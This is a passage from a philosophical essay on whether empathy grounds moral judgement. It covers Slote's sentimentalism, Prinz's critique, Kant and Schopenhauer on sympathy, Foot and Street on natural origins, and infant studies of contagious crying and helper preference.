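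The same pattern would appear if empathy were distorting our judgements, and Prinz interprets our preference for people near us that way. The match is also less tidy than Slote suggests. The philosopher Jörg Löschke examined six kinds of special duty that Slote recognises, such as duties to family and to people with whom we share our lives. Roughley and Schramme report that he concluded an empathy-based theory justifies two of them, an impartial theory justifies another two equally well, and the last two don't seem to be duties at all.

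Slote claims that the word "good", in its moral sense, refers to whatever causes the warm feelings towards agents that we get through empathy. The American philosopher Saul Kripke had similarly suggested that we identify some properties by their effects on us, although those effects are not part of the properties themselves. For example, red is whatever in objects causes people to have sensations of red, so tomatoes would be red even if nobody had eyes, and scientists can find out what that cause is.

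He then adds a step that has no counterpart for colours. We can catch warmth only from someone who feels it, so we can know without investigation that goodness is agents' warm concern for other people. He thinks this makes moral judgements objective. When we say that torturing babies for fun is wrong, we are talking about the torturer, and the chill we feel only shows us what we are talking about.

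Kauppinen (2017) argues in *Empathy as the Moral Sense?* that Slote can't combine these ideas. In Kripke's account, the description that fixes a word's reference is not part of its meaning. Astronomers may have introduced the name "Pluto" for the ninth planet, and the name still refers to Pluto though they no longer count Pluto as a planet. If "good" worked like that, it would refer to whatever warmed the people who first used the word, and someone without any empathy could use it correctly.

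Slote doesn't want that, so he makes the link with empathy part of the meaning. But then anyone who understood the word would see at once that people who act from empathy are good. Bloom and Prinz doubt whether acting from empathy is good, so they would be making a mistake about language. They may be wrong, but they don't seem confused about what a word means.

Kauppinen also describes Joachim, a dour shopkeeper who handles his customers' money honestly from a sense of duty and feels no warmth towards them. Immanuel approves of Joachim, recommends his shop and defends him against critics. On Slote's theory Immanuel cannot morally approve of Joachim, because Joachim has no warmth for him to catch. Slote could reply that Immanuel's attitude is respect and not moral approval, but that looks like redefining approval to save the theory.

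Disapproval is even harder for Slote to explain. A wrongdoer may be very pleased with himself, as Kauppinen says, and an onlooker who caught his mood would feel cheerful. The chill of disapproval has to come from the onlooker, so it isn't empathy. Watson, in *Comments on Michael Slote's moral sentimentalism*, makes the converse objection that we sometimes empathise with a person and still judge that she acted wrongly. These objections seem to refute the claim that moral judgement consists entirely of warmth and chill. They don't refute the more modest idea that kindness is one of the things we approve of and that we often recognise it through empathy.

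Pauer-Studer, in *Moral Sentimentalism and the Normativity of Empathy* (2016), doubts that Slote's account of how onlookers react to agents could explain why the agent herself is bound to do anything. Slote answers that much good conduct is unreflective, and that the nurse doesn't need to deliberate about whether kindness binds her. This is true of the nurse on a good night, but it is less helpful when she is tired and dislikes the patient, which is when she would need a reason.

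### Prinz: moral feeling without empathy

Prinz agrees with Hume that to judge an act wrong is to have a feeling of blame about it, but disagrees about where the feeling comes from. In his view, moral judgements consist of emotions such as anger, disgust, contempt, guilt and admiration, and people can have all of these without sharing anybody's feelings. He also denies that people need empathy to develop a moral sense or to act on one. Whether he is right about those two points depends mainly on clinical and experimental evidence.

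He argues against the idea that empathy is a component of moral judgement by comparing the feelings of the people concerned. If you help someone in need, she feels gratitude, along with a sense of debt and a wish to repay you. An onlooker who approves feels admiration but no debt. The onlooker doesn't share your feelings either, which are probably kindness or pity, and will admire you less if you are admiring yourself. Blame works the same way. The victim of a robbery feels vulnerable and desperate, while the onlooker is angry with the robber. The victim may be angry too, but the onlooker is angry even when a pickpocket's victim hasn't noticed the theft and so feels no anger.

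This defeats the view that approval is just the beneficiary's pleasure felt secondhand. Hume may not have held that view, since on another reading he thought the shared pleasure only causes our love for a generous person. The objection is also less of a problem for Smith. He describes approval as the pleasure of noticing that two feelings match, so it needn't resemble either of them. And we can resent the pickpocket on the woman's behalf, just as we feel resentment on behalf of the murdered man. Neil Roughley similarly suggests that indignation is the victim's resentment, which the onlooker comes to feel through empathy.

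Prinz replies that if I take over the victim's anger, and anger is already a form of disapproval, then empathy has only passed on existing disapproval. This works only if anger by itself involves thinking that somebody has done wrong. A tennis player can be furious with an opponent who beat her fairly, so perhaps it doesn't. Smith could then say that resentment becomes a moral judgement only when an impartial spectator would share it.

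But he has no such answer for Prinz's case of graffiti in a public park that other people in the area think is wonderful. Someone might still feel contempt for whoever painted it, even though there is no victim whose resentment they could share. So Prinz is right that moral judgements don't always contain empathy, although some may.

His cases against empathy as a cause of moral judgement are more varied. If someone steals from you, you are outraged, but it makes little sense to say you empathise with yourself. People often condemn an act simply because they classify it as stealing or torture, without thinking about the victim. Many people condemn sex between adult siblings even in a story where it harms no one. The victims of tax evasion are so scattered that hardly anyone pictures them, and people object to its unfairness instead.

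The sibling case is the weakest of these, because people may be responding to a risk of emotional damage that the story assumes away, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Peter Railton. Tax evasion is harder to explain in terms of empathy, because most people condemn the evader without imagining, say, the patients of a hospital that has run short of money.

A defender of empathy can argue that past empathy shaped the moral rules we now apply. Smith thought that we make most of our moral judgements by applying general rules, which we formed by generalising from our feelings about particular cases. In the philosopher Shaun Nichols's modern version, a rule counts as moral when it forbids the kind of act that would upset us even without the rule, although we can apply it without being upset at the time. So a man might condemn tax evasion without feeling anything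 for anyone, and his rule might still have grown out of sympathy with people whom cheats had hurt. This is possible, but Prinz was attacking the claim that each judgement needs an empathic response just before it, and a defender who relies on past empathy gives up that claim.

Prinz's best critics concede some of his points. Passos-Ferreira (2015), in *In defense of empathy*, accepts that people sometimes disapprove on gut feeling, but says that such feelings count as moral only in someone whose moral agency developed through empathy. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2019), in *Why does empathy matter for morality?*, answer a companion paper in which Prinz makes similar arguments. They grant that we don't need empathy to condemn an act that an established norm already covers. They also think that if empathy is only matching another person's emotion, most people would agree with Prinz that morality can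 do without it. Neither paper therefore refutes his argument about what causes moral judgements.

Isern-Mas and Gomila object that Prinz defines both morality and empathy too narrowly. For them, morality includes feeling bound by what other people demand of us, and empathy includes a caring attitude towards the other person. But Prinz calls that caring attitude concern, and he has a separate argument about it. We often feel concern for people because we already think someone has wronged them, so the judgement comes first. This isn't always so, since Mencius's onlooker feels concern for the child without judging anybody. But the same story supports Prinz's other point, that we can feel concern where there is nothing to condemn.

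### Empathy as a guide and as a justification

The replies are stronger on whether empathy is a guide to right and wrong. Suppose a man says something hurtful to a friend without noticing, and she tells him afterwards. He feels none of her hurt, but he believes her, regrets the remark and apologises. Prinz uses a case like this to show that we can learn from testimony what we would have learned from empathy. The man might even judge better for being calm, since her distress doesn't settle whether he did wrong, and she may have needed to hear what he said. Someone who measured wrongs by the empathy they aroused would condemn a friend's insensitive husband more harshly than a murderous dictator on the other side of the world.

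Some people can't tell others what they feel. Passos-Ferreira gives the example of babies in intensive care, and thinks the staff who make decisions about them must imagine their experience from the inside. The same goes for patients who have lost consciousness. Isern-Mas and Gomila add dilemmas and unfamiliar situations, where we have no rule to follow. They mention autistic people who want to help someone but describe struggling to know how.

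These examples show that we often need to work out what others feel, but not that we need to feel it ourselves. A nurse can recognize pain in a baby's face and imagine that the baby is in pain while staying calm. This is cognitive empathy, which Prinz isn't attacking. Passos-Ferreira's definition of empathy includes taking another person's perspective as well as sharing their emotion, so Prinz could accept much of what she defends.

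Prinz's argument is weaker when he says that other guides, such as outrage at injustice or an estimate of the harm, would serve us better. Passos-Ferreira points out that outrage leads to lynchings. Isern-Mas and Gomila observe that emotions respond to particular circumstances, and ask why partiality should disqualify empathy but not other emotions. Prinz anticipates this question, saying that empathy is essentially a relation between two individuals, whereas the proper object of anger is a kind of act, and that empathy may be the cause when our anger is partial. A lynching might even be an example, if sympathy for a supposed victim inflamed the mob. But people are also partial in their anger when nobody has suffered, as when they take an insult to their own flag far more seriously than an insult to someone else's. Estimates of harm don't have this fault, but people have to look for harm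 before they can estimate it, and Prinz accepts that empathy sometimes makes them look.

Partiality is not always a mistake, either. Isern-Mas and Gomila think that we owe different things to strangers, parents and friends, and that being impartial means not favouring our own interests. They also object that an imperfect mechanism can still be necessary. That is true, but Prinz's case against necessity rests on his counterexamples, not on empathy's faults. The part of his argument that holds up is that the strength of our empathy is a poor measure of how wrong something is. He has not shown that people who ignored their empathy altogether would make fewer mistakes.

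Prinz argued against empathy as a justification by pointing out that the harm makes a theft wrong, whether or not anybody shares the victim's feelings. He is right, but his own theory limits how far he can use this point. As Kauppinen describes that theory, an act is wrong when it is the kind of act that causes disapproval in the person judging it, so harm makes an act wrong only in combination with somebody's disposition to be angry about it. Prinz can reply that this disposition needn't involve empathy, and that a person who has it will cite the harm, not his own anger, as his reason. That reply is consistent, and it is enough to show that nobody has to cite shared feelings to justify a verdict. But he can't object to defenders of empathy merely because they make right and wrong depend on how people feel.

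Smith offers a better way to connect sympathy with justification. The fact that any informed and impartial onlooker would share the victim's resentment might count in favour of a verdict, even though one onlooker's distress proves nothing. Kauppinen defends a version of this view. Joachim's customers may be ungrateful, prejudiced against him or ignorant of his motives, so we should imagine customers without these defects and share the trust or gratitude they would feel. Isern-Mas and Gomila similarly think that people reach a justified judgement by empathising with an impartial spectator.

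Prinz's objections are mostly to empathy as people actually feel it, and they hardly apply to this version. But this version relies heavily on its list of defects that the spectator must lack. To imagine such a spectator, a person must already know that ingratitude and prejudice are faults, and that someone's nearness to us is no reason to believe him.

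## Whether a natural disposition can settle what is good

The fact that a feeling is part of human nature does not by itself show that an impartial spectator should have it. One might argue that because everybody feels alarm for a child at the edge of a well, the feeling is good and a person who lacks it has something wrong with them. Mencius came close to this argument when he called human nature good because everyone has the sprouts of virtue. The argument needs a further premise that connects what people feel to what is good.

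### "Is" and "ought"

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume complains that every moralist he has read starts by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, and then moves without warning from "is" to "ought". He thinks "ought" expresses a new relation, so these writers should explain how it could follow from sentences that don't contain it.

The argument that people naturally pity those who suffer, and therefore ought to help them, needs another premise. A defender could add that people ought to do whatever they are naturally disposed to do. That makes the argument valid, but it also implies that people ought to take revenge and favour their own tribe, since they are naturally disposed to do those things too. Alternatively, the defender could add that people ought to relieve suffering. That premise is much more plausible, but it makes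 the appeal to nature redundant, because we would have the same reason to help if we had learned pity rather than been born with it.

Hume also thought that the word "natural" was useless for telling virtue from vice. If it means "not miraculous", virtue and vice are both natural. If it means "common", heroic virtue is as unnatural as brutal barbarity, because both are rare. If it means "not artificial", neither virtue nor vice is natural, because people do good and bad things deliberately.

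Hume traced morality to human feelings. He says that however closely you examine a wilful murder, you will find passions, motives and thoughts, but you won't find the vice until you look within yourself and notice your disapproval. He also points out that nobody blames a sapling for overtopping and killing the oak that dropped its seed, though it stands in the same relation to the oak as a child who murders a parent.

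Hume is explaining what we do when we call murder vicious, not offering our disapproval as proof that murder is wrong. He may still seem to break his own rule against moving from "is" to "ought", but he meant that warning mainly for people who thought reason alone could discover right and wrong. He allows that our feelings can be corrected from the general point of view. Beyond that, his only answer to whether they are the right feelings to have is that nothing concerns us more than our own feelings and that they are enough to guide conduct.

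### Moore's open question

Moore argued that no definition can turn a fact about human nature into a fact about goodness. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he considers the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". On that definition, asking whether it is good to desire to desire something would mean asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, and nobody has anything so complicated in mind. Someone can also agree that we desire to desire a thing and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore thought this question would stay open under any definition, and he concluded that goodness is a simple property that cannot be defined.

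In another chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, he discussed the advice to live naturally. If "natural" means "normal", he argued, then the excellence of Socrates and Shakespeare was unnatural, but no less good. He even denied that health is obviously good. It sounds obvious because "healthy" in ordinary speech already implies something good, but a medical definition based on what is normal for an organism doesn't. "Empathy" can mislead in the same way. Calling somebody empathetic is usually praise, so "empathy is good" sounds like a truism. But the word also covers sharing a bully's glee, and we can ask whether that is good.

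In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore criticizes the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who seemed to define "right" as "conducive to the general happiness" and then use that definition to show that general happiness is the right end of action. Moore says that the principle may still be true, but that Bentham gave no reason for it. Similarly, empathy may be good even if "it is natural" is a bad reason for thinking so.

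The standard reply to Moore is that he confused concepts with properties. Nobody could have found out that water is H2O by reflecting on the word "water", but water and H2O are the same stuff. So goodness might be the same property as, say, relieving suffering, even though "it relieves suffering, but is it good?" is a sensible question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections to the view that "good" refers to a natural property in the way "water" refers to H2O. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that "water" leaves a gap for science to fill, because it means roughly "whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves". "Good" doesn't seem to mean "whatever explains" anything, so it has no such gap. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet whose inhabitants use "good" for what serves their clan, while we use it for what relieves suffering. The inhabitants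 say that feeding a starving stranger is not good, and we say that it is. If "good" works like "water", both statements are true, because the word refers to different things in each. But most people would think that we and the inhabitants disagree.

The encyclopedia reports no consensus on whether Moore's argument succeeds. Even if it fails, its failure would do little to support the argument from nature. Chemists needed evidence that water is H2O, and anyone who thinks that goodness is identical to whatever empathy favours needs evidence too. Showing that we are disposed to feel empathy isn't enough, because we are also disposed to feel envy.

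### Kant's philanthropist

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant rejected the idea of looking for duties in human nature. He thought a moral law such as "You ought not to lie" holds for every rational being, human or not, so it cannot be based on anything peculiar to human beings.

Kant describes people who are so sympathetic that they delight in spreading joy, with no thought of vanity or profit. They do their duty by helping others, but he says that their actions, however amiable, have no true moral worth. He compares them to people who serve the public because they like being honoured, and who deserve praise and encouragement but not esteem. He then imagines that such a sympathetic man falls into a grief so deep that other people's troubles no longer touch him. The man can still help, and he drags himself out of his numbness to do so purely because it is his duty. Kant says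 that his action then has moral worth for the first time. He says the same of an honest man who is cold by nature but helps anyway.

Part of Kant's reason is that sympathy leads people to do what duty requires only by luck. The doctor who moved the boy up the waiting list might have felt exactly what another doctor feels while sitting up with a dying patient, but only the second doctor acted rightly. Kant claims that motives other than duty sometimes produce lawful actions but more often produce unlawful ones. He gives no evidence for "more often", and it is probably false of sympathy. His argument doesn't need that claim, because even if sympathy always favoured the right action, the sympathetic man would be helping because he was inclined to, and would have no reason to continue if he lost the inclination.

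Kant's example of the sympathetic man doesn't show that it is better to help without sympathy, though people often read it that way. The man has no motive except sympathy, and Kant doesn't discuss someone who enjoys helping but would have helped anyway. A case that the philosopher Michael Stocker published in 1976 is more awkward for Kant. You are in hospital, a friend visits, and you discover that he came only because he thought it his duty. Most patients would be disappointed. Kant could reply that we want our friends to be fond of us, but that being fond of someone earns no moral credit. That seems reasonable, though it means that moral credit is only part of what we hope to find in a person.

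Kant returned to sympathy in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), and Fahmy's *Active Sympathetic Participation* (2009) examines what he asks of us there. Kant distinguishes a passive susceptibility to other people's feelings, which spreads between neighbours like warmth or a contagious disease, from a free capacity based on practical reason. Only the free capacity can be a duty. Nobody can feel sad on command, so we have no duty to share a person's sadness. But we do have a duty to take an active part in what happens to other people, and therefore an indirect duty to cultivate our natural compassion as a means to it. Kant says we should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where poor people live to escape painful feelings, which is what personal distress tempts us to do. He adds that nature gave us such feelings to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish.

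Fahmy, who admits she goes further than Kant's own text, thinks we should cultivate sympathy by exposing ourselves to other people's joys and sorrows and trying to remove whatever blocks our response, such as envy or resentment. We should also try to limit our sympathetic feelings to the ones we can endorse. A clever lawyer may win our sympathy for a drunk driver, and a self-pitying friend may want us to share a view of himself that we ought to reject. Most commentators think Kant values cultivated sympathy only because it makes us more useful. Fahmy argues that active participation is a duty in its own right, and that a standard English translation obscures this by using "share in others' feelings" where the German is closer to communicating with one another about our feelings. On either reading, sympathy alerts us to people's needs, and we use principles to decide which of our sympathies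 to accept.

### Schopenhauer's three incentives

In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued that only compassion gives an action moral worth, and that Kant had dismissed it as a motive. According to Philosophy Now's *Schopenhauer's Compassionate Morality*, he thought three incentives lie behind everything people do: egoism, the desire for one's own well-being; malice, the desire for another's woe; and compassion, the desire for another's well-being. He thought everyone has all three, in very unequal proportions.

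Schopenhauer argues by elimination. If you help somebody for your own benefit, your action may be useful but has no moral worth, and actions done from malice obviously have none, which leaves compassion. Mannion (2019), in *Mitleid, Metaphysics and Morality*, describes him as looking for an incentive that is free of selfish concerns and morally opposite to malice.

Schopenhauer also appealed to the case of two young men, Caius and Titus, who each plan to murder a rival in love and then change their minds. Caius gives a philosopher's reason, for example that the maxim of his action could not be a universal law. Titus says that once he began his preparations, he saw clearly what was going to happen to the other man and felt sorry for him. Schopenhauer asked which of them is the better man.

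Most readers will choose Titus, and the case is a good counterweight to Kant's grieving philanthropist. Schopenhauer's argument by elimination is less convincing, because the philanthropist seems to act from none of the three incentives (egoism, malice and compassion). Schopenhauer thought that "ought" makes sense only where there is a threat or a promise, so a man who obeys it is acting from egoism. It is hard to see how anyone could check this claim about everybody's hidden motives.

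Schopenhauer thought egoism and malice were as natural as compassion, so he can't have chosen compassion because it is natural. He chose it because he already believed that an action has moral worth only when it aims at somebody else's good. His maxim was to injure no one and to help everyone as much as you can, but the doctor with the waiting list can't do both, because helping the boy injures the girl. Schopenhauer saw that compassion doesn't always arise when we need it, and thought people should turn it into firm principles and keep to them. In a case like the doctor's, then, he would rely on the principle, though he thought its force came from compassion.

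### Natural virtue and natural goodness

Aristotle was more tolerant of natural feeling than Kant. His *Nicomachean Ethics* accepts that we are in some sense just or brave from birth. But children and animals have these dispositions too, and the dispositions do harm when reason doesn't guide them, as a strong body moving without sight may stumble badly. Similarly, someone who feels intensely for others but doesn't reason well can do more damage than someone who feels little.

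Aristotle thinks a natural disposition becomes virtue in the strict sense through practical wisdom, the kind of reason that lets a person judge well how to act in a particular situation. The kind doctor would need it to think of the girl she has never met. Unlike Kant, Aristotle expects a good person's feelings to become part of her virtue, so that she helps gladly and at the right time. He also thinks that nobody can have practical wisdom without a good character, so the doctor can't rely on a clever but uncaring colleague to judge for her.

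The English philosopher Philippa Foot developed an Aristotelian account of where the standard of goodness comes from. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she starts from judgements about plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots, so an oak with feeble ones is defective. Something is also wrong with a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt, and with a bee that finds nectar but doesn't do the dance that shows other bees where it is. These judgements depend on how oaks, wolves and bees live, not on what we like. Foot thought that moral judgements about people have the same structure. Human beings can't live well without help and without trusting one another's promises, so a person who is indifferent to other people's needs is defective, much as the wolf that doesn't hunt is.

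If Foot is right, facts about our species can justify claims about what is good, including the claim that concern for others is good. The obvious objection is that cruelty and favouritism are also part of the life of our species. Human groups have often prospered by raiding their neighbours. Male lions commonly kill cubs fathered by other males, and by the same reasoning a lion that spared them might count as defective.

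Under Foot's theory, most members of a species can fail to achieve its good, as most acorns never become oaks. She also didn't think that the human good consists of surviving and having children, so choosing to remain childless is not in itself a defect. She could therefore say that cruelty, however common, is no part of living well. But that depends on what counts as living well. Members of a warlike tribe who are kind to one another may live well by most measures, and we can condemn them only if the good of the people they raid also counts. Human natural history doesn't settle whether it does. Foot could reply that our way of life includes acting on reasons, and that other people's needs give us reasons to act, whoever those people are. That may be true, but then the argument depends on a claim about reasons that studying our species could not have established.

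### If natural selection shaped empathy

Some philosophers think the natural origins of our moral feelings count against those feelings. They can argue this without repeating the mistakes that Hume and Moore described. Nuccetelli notes in *Moral Knowledge* that evolutionary theorists now seem able to claim that they can make their challenge without defining a moral concept in natural terms or inferring what people ought to do. They ask whether we should still trust a belief once we know what caused it.

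The philosopher Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that somebody had slipped you this pill, you should stop being confident that Napoleon lost until you had independent evidence, though you shouldn't conclude that he won. Joyce thinks natural selection gave us our moral beliefs in a similar way. Our ancestors came to have these beliefs because they helped people cooperate, and the beliefs would have helped whether or not they were true.

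Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes a related argument against moral realists, who think some things are good or bad independently of anybody's attitudes. People everywhere tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return favours, and that altruists deserve admiration. Ancestors with these tendencies would have left more descendants. Street argues that selection worked on simpler leanings, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and that our judgements grew out of these leanings rather than being inherited themselves. If we had evolved more like lions, we would judge the killing of infants differently.

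A realist has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to moral truth. If they are unrelated, only luck could have led us to moral truth, which Street compares to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If they are related, the realist has to say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street considers this a poor scientific hypothesis. A mother who feels that her baby's hunger calls for food will have more surviving children because she feeds the baby, and adding that her feeling is correct explains nothing further. The hypothesis is even worse at explaining why people are inclined to treat outsiders badly, which many of us now think is wrong.

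Realists may hope that we can correct for natural selection's influence on our moral judgements by reflecting on them. Street answers that when we reflect on a moral judgement, we can only test it against our other moral judgements, which selection has also influenced.

When the man at the station shares the crying woman's misery, he learns that she is miserable, and Street's argument need not cast doubt on this. She accepts that selection can make creatures good at detecting important facts about their surroundings, such as fires and predators, and other people's moods may well be among those facts. Her argument does cast doubt on his further conviction that the woman's misery is bad in itself and that anyone would have a reason to relieve it.

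Realists have replied in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that our attitudes track moral facts all fail. Others accept that selection didn't track moral truth but explain in another way why we got some of it right. Suppose that pain really is bad. Pain usually accompanies injury, so selection made us hate it and call it bad, and our belief is true although its truth didn't cause it. David Enoch argues similarly from the value of survival. These replies assume a moral truth in order to show that we can know moral truths, which invites the objection that they are circular, but we can't check our eyesight without using our senses either. The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) records a related and common response, that Street's argument would also make what we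 have reason to *believe* depend on our attitudes, which is much harder to accept. Against this, *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that the realism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon needs no tracking and so escapes Street's version of the dilemma, but runs into another version.

Street also argues that even the badness of pain depends on an attitude. Some patients report after surgery or medication that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. She concludes that a sensation is bad only because the creature that has it dislikes it. A realist can accept much of this and still say that once a creature dislikes what it feels, its suffering is bad whatever anyone else thinks about it. That is enough to support compassion, which concerns the suffering of people who do mind what they feel.

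In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that natural selection easily explains why we favour our relatives, but not why we think everybody's good matters equally, so only the favouritism loses its authority. If they were right, evolution would discredit the partial side of empathy and spare impartial concern. But impartial concern also depends on the belief that suffering is bad, which selection explains very easily. The argument also doesn't particularly support Prinz's preference for relying on anger at injustice, because anger at people who cheat or harm us is among the easiest reactions to explain by evolution.

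### By what standard empathy goes wrong

Anyone who says that empathy has bad results must have some way of telling bad results from good ones. In the waiting list case, we judged that the doctor was wrong because the girl lost more than the boy gained.

That standard may come from outside empathy. Kant would look for it in reason, and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's. A defender of empathy who accepts either view has to give up the claim that empathy justifies our moral judgements, but she can still claim that it often causes them, that children need it to develop a moral sense, and that it gets people to help. The critic has to explain how we know the standard and why the arguments of Joyce and Street don't apply to it. He can't simply point to our dismay at what happened to the girl, because that dismay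 may itself be sympathy.

The standard may instead be empathy after some correction. On this view, we think the doctor was wrong because we feel for the girl too when we hear about her. Hume's general point of view and Smith's spectator both correct sympathy with more sympathy. A critic who accepts this can't object to empathy itself, only to people stopping too soon, after feeling for whoever is in front of them.

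The defender then has to admit that something besides empathy does part of the correcting. Suppose the doctor meets the girl as well, feels for her, and still feels more for the boy, who is chatty and reminds her of her son. To set aside the difference in her feelings, she needs a rule that equal pains count equally, and she won't get it by empathising with each patient in turn. But the rule alone isn't enough, because a doctor who cared about nobody's pain could follow it by ignoring both children. Something has to make pain matter in the first place, and concern for the people who suffer it is the obvious candidate. Bloom and de Waal disagree about whether people can have that concern without ever sharing feelings.

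Street's own view suggests another answer. She says that a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if this judgement would not survive scrutiny in light of his other values. By this standard, empathy goes wrong when it conflicts with what we would value after thinking everything through, including fairness, the number of people affected, and what we would feel for the people we overlooked. Critics and defenders of empathy would both have to concede that neither empathy nor the critics' preferred principles start with more authority than the other. They would also have to accept that a man whose values were consistently tribal, and who had his facts right, would be making no mistake.

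## Evidence from infants, twins and animals on whether empathy is innate

Research can show whether empathy is part of human nature, though it may not settle what is good. Mencius thought people are born with compassion, while Xunzi thought they have to acquire goodness. Newborns seem to offer the most direct test, because they have had only a few days to learn.

### Newborns who cry when others cry

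In 1971 the psychologist Marvin Simner played recordings to three-day-old babies. They cried more at the sound of another newborn crying than at white noise, a computer-generated cry, or the cry of an older infant. Other researchers, including Hoffman, got similar results, and in one experiment newborns cried less at a baby chimpanzee's cries than at another newborn's. By itself this is at most emotional contagion, since a three-day-old need not know that its distress started with somebody else, though many writers have treated it as the beginning of empathy.

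Newborns who cry when they hear another baby cry may not even be showing emotional contagion. Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf (2017) argued in *Do Infants Really Experience Emotional Contagion?* that they may be reacting to the sound of the cry and not to the distress in it, just as people shudder at fingernails on a blackboard without sharing anybody's feelings. White noise is a poor comparison because it lacks the features that make crying so unpleasant to hear. The early recordings also lasted four to six minutes, and the babies often took two or three minutes to become distressed. When later researchers played only one minute, infants rarely became upset.

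Ruffman, Then and colleagues (2019) used a better comparison in *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*. They showed adults and two-year-olds videos of a baby laughing, crying or babbling, and of a calm baby with white noise that matched the sound of crying. The toddlers looked happiest during the laughter. They looked slightly unhappy during both the crying and the noise, and responded no differently to crying than to babbling.

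In 2025, Vreden, Renner and colleagues reported a larger test in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, with 313 infants aged ten to eleven months. 203 lived in the Ugandan city of Mbarara, 53 in rural Uganda and 57 in north-east England. Each infant sat on its mother's lap and watched bubbles rise on a screen while a one-minute recording played. The researchers covered the mother's ears so that she could not pass on her own reaction. Every infant heard crying once, and also heard either laughter, babbling or a siren edited to rise and fall in loudness as crying does. The researchers rated the infants' faces and voices from 0 to 3 for signs of emotion, and used a thermal camera to measure nose temperature, which changes with emotional arousal.

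The infants showed more distress at crying than at the siren, but only by 0.16 on the four-point scale. Their noses changed temperature more during crying than during either the siren or the babbling, so neither unpleasant noise nor the sound of a human voice seems to fully explain the reaction. But laughter changed their temperature about as much as crying did, so the thermal results don't show that the infants caught distress. The camera measured how stirred up they were, not what they felt. Infants whose temperature changed more were also no more likely to look upset.

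Vreden and colleagues found that the infants' facial expressions did not differ reliably between the three places, but the British infants' noses changed temperature by about half a degree more than the Ugandan infants' did. They had expected the bodily reaction to be the same everywhere and the Ugandan infants to show less on their faces, because mothers in some rural African communities prefer babies who don't express much emotion.

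### Learning to catch a feeling

Ten-month-old infants have had plenty of time to learn, so these results can't show that contagion is innate. In *Empathy is not in our genes*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that even newborns may have learned it. Newborns cry a lot, and each time they hear their own crying while they feel distressed. Eventually, the sound of anyone crying may make them feel distressed.

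A baby can't see its own face, so it must learn to catch feelings from faces without watching its own expressions. Heyes thinks parents teach it without meaning to, by copying its expressions. In one study of Western families, mothers and babies made matching expressions or sounds about once a minute when face to face, and in 79% of cases the mother was copying the baby. People also learn by reacting to the same event together, as when a football crowd winces at a missed goal.

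Like this theory, Hume's account of sympathy starts from learned associations, such as the one between winces and pain, so his sentimentalism does not need contagion to be innate. Mencius's talk of sprouts, however, suggests that compassion begins without learning. He could be right even if Heyes is right that contagion is learned. If Batson is right that people can feel concern without sharing a feeling, concern might be innate although contagion is not.

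Heyes supports her theory that the response is learned with the finding that newborns cry more at other newborns' cries than at those of older infants. If babies had evolved to respond to distress, it is hard to see why an older infant's distress should affect them less. But an older infant's cry sounds less like the baby's own, so a learned response to it should be weaker. There is also some evidence that newborns cry most at recordings of themselves. Another experiment found the reverse, and Heyes suggests that those babies were bored with their own cries, having produced them only thirty seconds earlier. That is possible, but her theory then needs an extra assumption to explain the second result. A decisive experiment would need babies who can hear but have never heard themselves cry.

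Heyes's evidence from adults and rats is also suggestive. In 1982 Basil Englis and colleagues repeatedly gave people an unpleasant experience when another person looked pleased, or a pleasant one when the other person was in distress. After sixteen trials, the participants' faces and bodies showed indifference to the other person's feelings or reacted in the opposite direction. This shows that learning can change emotional contagion, but not that learning created it. People learn to like coffee, for example, though their dislike of bitter tastes may still be innate. Rats freeze when they see another rat receive an electric shock, but only if they have been shocked themselves. This fits Heyes's theory well, though the rats may also have learned from being shocked that squealing means danger, and be afraid for themselves.

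If she is right, a society could lose much of its capacity for empathy by raising children among callous people. It could also extend empathy to people it now leaves out.

### Choosing the helper

Some psychologists look for innate morality in how babies respond to kindness. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom (later a critic of empathy) described a puppet show in which a climber tries and fails to get up a hill. One character pushes the climber up and another pushes it down. When offered both characters, all twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Critics objected that the infants had simply enjoyed seeing the climber bounce at the top of the hill, and Hamlin (2015) defended the original interpretation.

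*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a much larger replication, did not reproduce the preference for helpers. Researchers in 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and included 567 of them in the analysis. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Other infants saw the same pushes applied to a lifeless object, and 55.85% of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

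The psychologist Michael Frank, who worked on the project, offers two explanations in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (Babies Learning Language, 2024). The 2007 result may have been a fluke or caused by a flaw in the design. Or infants may prefer helpers, but not in the videos that all 37 laboratories used, which may have been too fast. Frank notes that a 2018 review had found the preference in quite a few studies, though it varied between laboratories. His second explanation is reasonable, but it means that experts who set out to produce the effect did not know how. Until they do, the 2007 experiment is weak evidence for anything innate.

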